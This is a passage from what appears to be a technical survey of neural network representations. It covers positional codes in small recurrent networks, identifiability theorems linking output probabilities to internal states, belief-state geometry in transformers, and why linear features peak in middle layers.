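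The positional code is in the cell state. Changing only the cell state worked almost as well as changing both it and the vector that the output layer reads (0.89 against 0.90), while changing only the latter never worked. In this network, the stored phonemes violate P1 as well as P4, because a nonlinear step separates the cell state from the softmax.

The spiral lies between the onion code and a separate subspace for each position. If the angle between successive positions grew to 90 degrees and each turn led into new dimensions, the positions would no longer overlap. Momeni and colleagues suggest testing whether the angle grows with network size, which would connect the small GRUs with the large ones. They have examined only one trained network so far, so neither the spiral nor its dependence on size is established for LSTMs in general.

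### Related codes in other networks

Another study of GRUs is compatible with an onion code but cannot confirm one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the states of several kinds of network, including GRUs that reverse lists of letters, by the formula

W (Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

Each f_i is a vector for a letter, and each r_i is a vector for that letter's position. The product f_i ⊗ r_i consists of every number in f_i multiplied by every number in r_i, W is a matrix, and b is a fixed vector. When the researchers replaced the original states with these approximations, the networks' behaviour changed little.

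The formula covers both kinds of code. If the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear procedure can recover exactly which letter is in each position. In the toy onion model, the position "vectors" are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, which are multiples of one another, so the procedure fails. McCoy and colleagues note that one cannot tell from a good fit which member of this broad family a network uses. Their result supports the idea that the state is a sum of letters bound to their positions, but not that each position has its own subspace.

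The nearest finding in transformers comes from *Order by Scale*, which reports that a small attention-only transformer, trained in a controlled setting, encodes the order of its inputs in a weighted sum. For example, one order might correspond to 0.7a + 0.3b and the opposite order to 0.3a + 0.7b. The order depends on which weight is larger, whereas the onion code assigns a definite size to each position. The abstract leaves the search for such a mechanism in large language models to future work.

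*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* examined a toy transformer of this kind, trained to copy ordered pairs of tokens. In one sparse autoencoder, a single element's activation correlated at 0.81 with how much more the transformer attended to the first token than to the second. Rescaling this activation swapped the two output tokens in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of cases where the element was active. The autoencoder can represent this information, but an analysis that records only whether an element is active would miss it.

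State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks that compete with transformers in language modelling, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with these models in mind. No published work appears to have tested a state-space model for an onion code. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a token's influence on Mamba's state falls exponentially with its distance from the current token. This makes the latest tokens the strongest, the opposite of the order in the GRUs, but exponential decay alone does not show that the model uses magnitude to identify positions. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) studied Mamba on a task where the model stores key-value pairs and later returns the value for a given key. The raw state was hard to interpret, but projecting it into vocabulary space revealed the stored pairs. An onion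 code would be poorly suited to this task because any pair may be needed at any time.

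## Which concepts the output constrains inside a network

Small GRUs trained with and without feedback can repeat the same sequences but store them in different codes. Correct outputs therefore do not determine the code inside a network, although they do determine a good deal about its final state. Theorems on identifiability describe how much. A representation is identifiable if any two models with the same output probabilities must share it, apart from some simple change such as a linear map.

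### What equal probabilities fix in the final state

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved the basic result for models that end in a softmax over dot products. Suppose two models give every token the same probability after every text. Their log-odds then agree for every pair of tokens. Let the final states h and h′ have d numbers each, and choose d pairs of tokens. Write the difference vectors of these pairs as the columns of a matrix, D for the first model and D′ for the second. Equal log-odds mean that

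Dᵀ h(x) = D′ᵀ h′(x) for every text x.

If both matrices are invertible, then h′(x) = A h(x), where A = (D′ᵀ)⁻¹ Dᵀ. Since A does not depend on the text, one linear map turns every final state of the first model into the corresponding state of the second.

For example, let the difference vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a first model and (2, 0) and (1, 1) in a second. If a text has the state (4, 3) in the first model, its log-odds for the two pairs are 4 and 3. The only state in the second model with the same log-odds is (2, 1).

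The diversity condition is the requirement that the matrices be invertible. The difference vectors must therefore point in d independent directions, which takes at least d + 1 tokens. Language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions, and Roeder and colleagues argue that a network with random starting weights almost certainly meets the condition.

An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel, so a concept that has a direction in one model's final state also has one in the other's. Likewise, if a linear probe can read a concept from one final state, a linear probe can read it from the other. If two models give equal probabilities, the weekdays therefore span the same number of dimensions in both final states. But the map can change lengths and angles, so the weekdays may form a regular circle in one model and a stretched ellipse in the other.

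Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. After the best linear alignment, states from the last layer correlated more strongly between models than states from three earlier layers. This result agrees with the theorem but does not test it exactly, because models of different sizes do not have identical output probabilities.

### When the conditions fail

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) removed the diversity condition and allowed the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose the final state has three numbers but every unembedding vector has a zero in the third place. The third number then affects no logit. One model could set it to zero and another to the square of the first number, so the states would lie on a plane in one model and on a curved surface in the other. They prove that two models have the same probabilities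 exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the logits, whatever the other parts contain.

The title refers to a property that all models with the same probabilities share if one of them has it. Take a text s and a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the part of the final state that determines the answer might be

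A_q h(s) + a_q,

where the matrix A_q and the vector a_q are the same for every text. The state after the text alone would then already contain the answer in linear form, before the question arrives. If this holds for one model, it holds for every model with the same probabilities, provided the directions involved lie in the part that affects the logits. The theorem does not establish that any language model has the property.

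Equality of probabilities is also a demanding assumption. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so no model can match a true distribution in which some continuations never occur. Two models may both come close to the data, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of closeness, does not guarantee similar final states.

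Two models can make nearly the same predictions while arranging the seven weekdays differently on a circle. Suppose the first model spaces the days evenly in calendar order, with unembedding vectors of length 20 and final states of length 1. When the state points at the right day, that day gets a probability of 0.999. A second model puts the days in a shuffled order and moves each state to its day's new place, so the right day still gets 0.999. For most shuffled orders, no linear map turns the first arrangement into the second, because a linear map that carries the heptagon onto itself keeps neighbouring corners together. The models' predictions differ only in how the remaining 0.001 is divided among the wrong days, which changes the log-odds between those days considerably but hardly affects the loss.

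Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice. Among image classifiers they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some pairs performed similarly but had dissimilar representations. They also constructed a stricter measure of closeness, based on the variation of log-probability differences, and models that are close by this measure do have similar representations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure. The calendar order of the weekdays in the final state is therefore guaranteed only to the extent that the model must get the probabilities of unlikely days right.

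### Recoding an intermediate state

Even exact equality of the probabilities says much less about an intermediate layer. Let h be the state there and g everything the network does afterwards. Choose any invertible map T, replace h by T(h), and let the later layers begin by undoing the change. The output is

g(T⁻¹(T(h))) = g(h),

so every probability stays the same, and so does the loss.

Suppose an intermediate state has two numbers, x for the verdict of a film review (−1 for negative, 0 for neutral, 1 for positive) and y for its language (1 for formal, 0 for informal). Let T map (x, y) to (x, y + x²).

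| Review | Original state | Recoded state |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, informal | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Neutral, informal | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Positive, informal | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Negative, formal | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Neutral, formal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Positive, formal | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

In the original state, both features have a concept direction and a linear probe can read both. After recoding, a probe can still read the verdict from the first number, but the verdict no longer has a concept direction, because for informal reviews the step from negative to neutral is (1, −1) and the step from neutral to positive is (1, 1). Formality still has a direction, because changing a review from informal to formal always adds (0, 1). But no linear probe can separate formal from informal reviews, because the state for a neutral formal review, (0, 1), lies exactly halfway between the states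 for negative and positive informal reviews, (−1, 1) and (1, 1).

The later layers only have to subtract x² from the second number. For these three values, x² equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so two neurons can add x² to the second number and two more can subtract it.

The output probabilities therefore cannot guarantee a concept direction or a working probe in an intermediate layer, because the layer can be recoded without changing those probabilities. The closure proof for weekdays still holds, because it applies to any seven distinct states and an invertible recoding keeps them distinct. Liu and colleagues accordingly restrict their theorem to the last layer and call extending it to intermediate layers an open problem.

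### What narrows this freedom

Some invertible maps of a real network's state would require extra computation in later layers. Each layer reads the state through weighted sums, so a single neuron can use a feature directly only if such a sum can read it. In the recoded example, a neuron can respond to formality only after other neurons have removed x². Lee and colleagues mention an early proposal that networks tend to represent information so that it can be retrieved with little computation. The weighted sums are part of the network's design, but this tendency is a conjecture about training. It also applies only to information the next layer needs, which in the network that compares two coins is the value of each coin, not whether they match.

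Residual connections also make it harder for a network to change how it encodes a concept. Each layer only adds to the state, so changing the code means adding something that a later layer cancels. A code therefore plausibly persists through several layers once it is in place. This does not make the code linear, since the four neurons in the film-review example also work by addition.

Capacity affects how a network encodes features, but this has been demonstrated only in small networks. Larger GRUs gave positions their own subspaces, while smaller ones distinguished them by magnitude. In autoencoders, the circle of months disappeared as the hidden state grew. The GRUs without feedback showed that size is not the only factor, and these experiments do not establish which code to expect in a large language model.

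Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent aligns difference vectors in a simplified model of the final state. Marconato and colleagues point out that published plots often show parallel differences after states are reduced to their principal components. Large distortions in the part of the state that doesn't affect the logits could dominate such plots. They argue that either the diversity condition holds in these models or something in training or architecture keeps the distortions small, but they leave open which.

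Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, obtain a theorem for intermediate layers by limiting what the later layers may do. Let 1 + L be a bound on the factor by which the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If the outputs are identifiable, the intermediate states of two trained models agree up to a rigid motion (rotation, reflection and shift), with an error of at most

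ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. With L = 0 the agreement is exact. The film-review recoding violates this condition, because the layer that straightens the state shrinks the distance between neutral and positive informal reviews from 1.41 to 1.

The bound loosens quickly as distortion grows. The square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for one of 10%. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is difficult to test, although common training methods push networks towards it. Their experiment on two small GPT-style models tests the older linear result for the last layer, not the new result. It is also unclear whether language models come close to meeting the condition. Llama 3.1 represents the sums 9 and 21 differently before it answers "September" to both, which suggests that later layers shrink some distances almost to zero.

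### Four kinds of concept

How much the output constrains a concept depends on what the model has to do with it at a given token.

| Kind of concept | Example | What correct outputs require |
|---|---|---|
| Present contrast | "King" or "queen" after "Long live the" | The right log-odds, which are linear in the final state |
| Graded value | The weekday that answers a calendar question | Enough dimensions in the final state for the required probabilities |
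| Deferred information | The monarch's gender after "The queen" | That the information can reach later predictions, in any form |
| Working quantity | The sum 14 on the way to "February" | Nothing beyond the right answer |

Whether the output constrains a concept can change from one token to the next. For example, it constrains gender when the model has to choose between "her" and "his".

For present contrasts, the output also determines whether several word pairs share a direction. Marconato and colleagues prove that two pairs' difference vectors are parallel, within the part that affects the logits, exactly when one pair's log-odds are a fixed multiple of the other's after every text. Researchers could therefore use predicted probabilities to check whether gender has a single direction, without looking inside the model. The chess sentence that favours "queen" over "king" violates the fixed-multiple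 condition.

The output constrains the intermediate quantities in a model's computation least. A model might find the month by ordinary addition or by rotation around a circle, and if both methods always give the same probabilities, the output does not determine which one the model uses. A model could even produce those probabilities without computing a sum.

### Graded values and the shape of a belief

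*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a graded value with a known correct answer. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number came close to that distribution. The researchers call the model's implicit estimate of μ and σ its belief.

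As μ varied from 300 to 700, the hidden states followed a smooth curve. Linear probes distinguished nine values of μ, and their accuracy rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs, so no single direction separated values across the whole range.

The log-odds equation shows how much of this the task requires. For a normal distribution, the log-odds of the number n against the number m are

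(n − m) μ/σ² − (n² − m²)/(2σ²).

The log-odds are linear in μ/σ² and 1/σ². A plane would therefore be enough for the final state to represent both quantities, and the state could move along a straight line as the mean μ changes with σ fixed. A state halfway between those for means of 300 and 700 would then give a mean of 500 and the same σ.

Sarfati and colleagues tried this in the last layer, with σ at 100. When they moved the states in a straight line to a mean of 500, the predicted distribution became much too wide. Moving along the curve kept it closer to the target. The model must therefore depart from the ideal case, either in the rescaling just before the output layer or in the probabilities it gives to numbers far from the mean. Such numbers rarely occur, so errors in their probabilities add little to the training loss, but they can curve the path of the final states. The experiment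 is good evidence that straight-line steering can fail close to the output, but it doesn't show that a changing mean has to follow a curve there.

These beliefs are about hidden properties of the source, but the next number depends on them directly. Beliefs that don't affect the next token are a harder test of what training preserves.

### Beliefs that matter only later

Consider a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next bit is random and the one after it is 0. An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the second bit was the random one or the fixed 0. For this observer, the next bit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 with probability 1/4. The two observers therefore make the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for the bit after that.

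In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sources of this kind. An ideal observer assigns a probability to each hidden state of the source and updates these probabilities with every token. The researchers tested whether a linear map could recover these probabilities, called the observer's belief, from the transformer's activations.

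One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its hidden state form a fractal inside a triangle. A plane in the 64-dimensional final layer reproduced this fractal closely. The pattern also held on data left out of the fit, but shuffling the beliefs among the inputs destroyed it. In Mess3, different beliefs generally lead to different next-token predictions, so the final layer generally has to distinguish them for the output to be accurate.

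The other source, RRXOR, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. No single layer, including the final one, represented the beliefs well, but a linear map recovered them from the states of all layers joined into one vector. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched those between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

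The RRXOR result is somewhat weaker evidence, because the joined vector gives the linear map several times as many inputs and the main text describes the shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3. The pattern does fit how a transformer works. Attention in each layer reads the states that earlier tokens had on entering that layer, so later tokens can use every state of an earlier token except the final one. Only the output layer reads that final state, so information that matters only for later predictions has no function there.

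*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimizing the next-token loss in recurrent networks also makes longer continuations statistically indistinguishable from the data. This confirms that a network has to keep the information in some form, but it does not determine how the network encodes it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It solves RRXOR perfectly, although no linear map recovers the beliefs from its states. Trained transformers learned a linear code for the same task, so the task alone cannot explain the code, and training must contribute. This is the clearest evidence that training limits how a network can encode information, but it comes from very small networks.

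### How training creates deferred information

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced where such features come from by dividing the training signal for a state into three parts. In direct learning, the error on the next token changes how the network builds the state. In pre-caching, errors on later tokens do this through attention. In circuit sharing, a feature that helps at one token also appears at others where it is useless, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token.

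They applied this to a transformer trained on Othello games. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes decoded these squares better than the others in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. For the irrelevant squares, the effect of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −4.7 to 2.7, in the paper's units). Pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) both had positive effects, which explains why the network stores these squares.

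Small language models trained on children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with pre-caching and 3.29 without it, but probes for parts of speech and sentence structure worked about equally well on both. Grammar seems useful enough for predicting the next word that the model learns it without any training signal from later words. Gender after "The queen" might arise in any of the three ways, and the output at that token would not be enough to tell which.

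### Why linear evidence peaks in the middle

The theorems about directions concern the last layer, but most of the experimental support comes from other layers. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers and then decline towards the output. In a 28-layer model, layer 15 was best for a group of traits that included refusal, flattery and truthfulness. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through the network. However, several nonlinear cases come from the last layer, including a spiral of numbers in models that add two-digit numbers.

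The decline is less surprising given that the last layer is used to predict the next word. The sentiment of a review influences many later words but seldom decides the next one, so it is mostly deferred information, which the final state can lose without harm. The irrelevant Othello squares and the RRXOR beliefs fade similarly towards the output. A spiral in the last layer does not contradict the theorems either, because numbers, like weekdays, do not satisfy P2.

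This explains why late layers lose information but not why middle layers represent it linearly, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. A study they discuss, by Merullo and colleagues, suggests that the training data matter. A single linear map from a middle-layer state could predict the other half of a relation, such as a country's capital, only when the two words often occurred together in the training text. The survey's count of cases by layer is weak evidence because it reflects where researchers chose to look. The weekday circles, for instance, come from intermediate layers.

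### Formation and use

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to two claims that the literature often runs together. The first concerns formation, meaning whether the network produces a state from which a linear map can read the feature. For a given model, layer, feature and set of texts, they require a matrix W and a vector b such that

E[ℓ(W h(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε.

Here y(x) is the true value of the feature for the text x, ℓ measures the probe's error, E is the average over the texts, and ε is an error limit chosen in advance. The second claim, about use, holds if a specified change to the representation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

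Shai and colleagues showed that the network forms beliefs, but they did not intervene on those beliefs to test whether the network uses them. Sarfati and colleagues tested both formation and use. To predict correctly, a network must use the relevant information in some form, but the film-review example shows that the information need not be linearly readable.

Lee and colleagues define what it means for a network to use a feature only for features that have already passed the linear test. Their definition therefore excludes the second token in a small GRU's onion code, although changing that token in the code changes the output in the predicted way.

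A test of whether a model uses deferred information has to look beyond the next token. Rofin and colleagues ran such a test on Gemma 2 2B by removing one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time. They divided the total change in the model's predictions for later tokens by the change in its prediction for the next one. A feature with a high ratio could look unused in an experiment that measured only the next-token prediction. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often related to programming code and other formal text.
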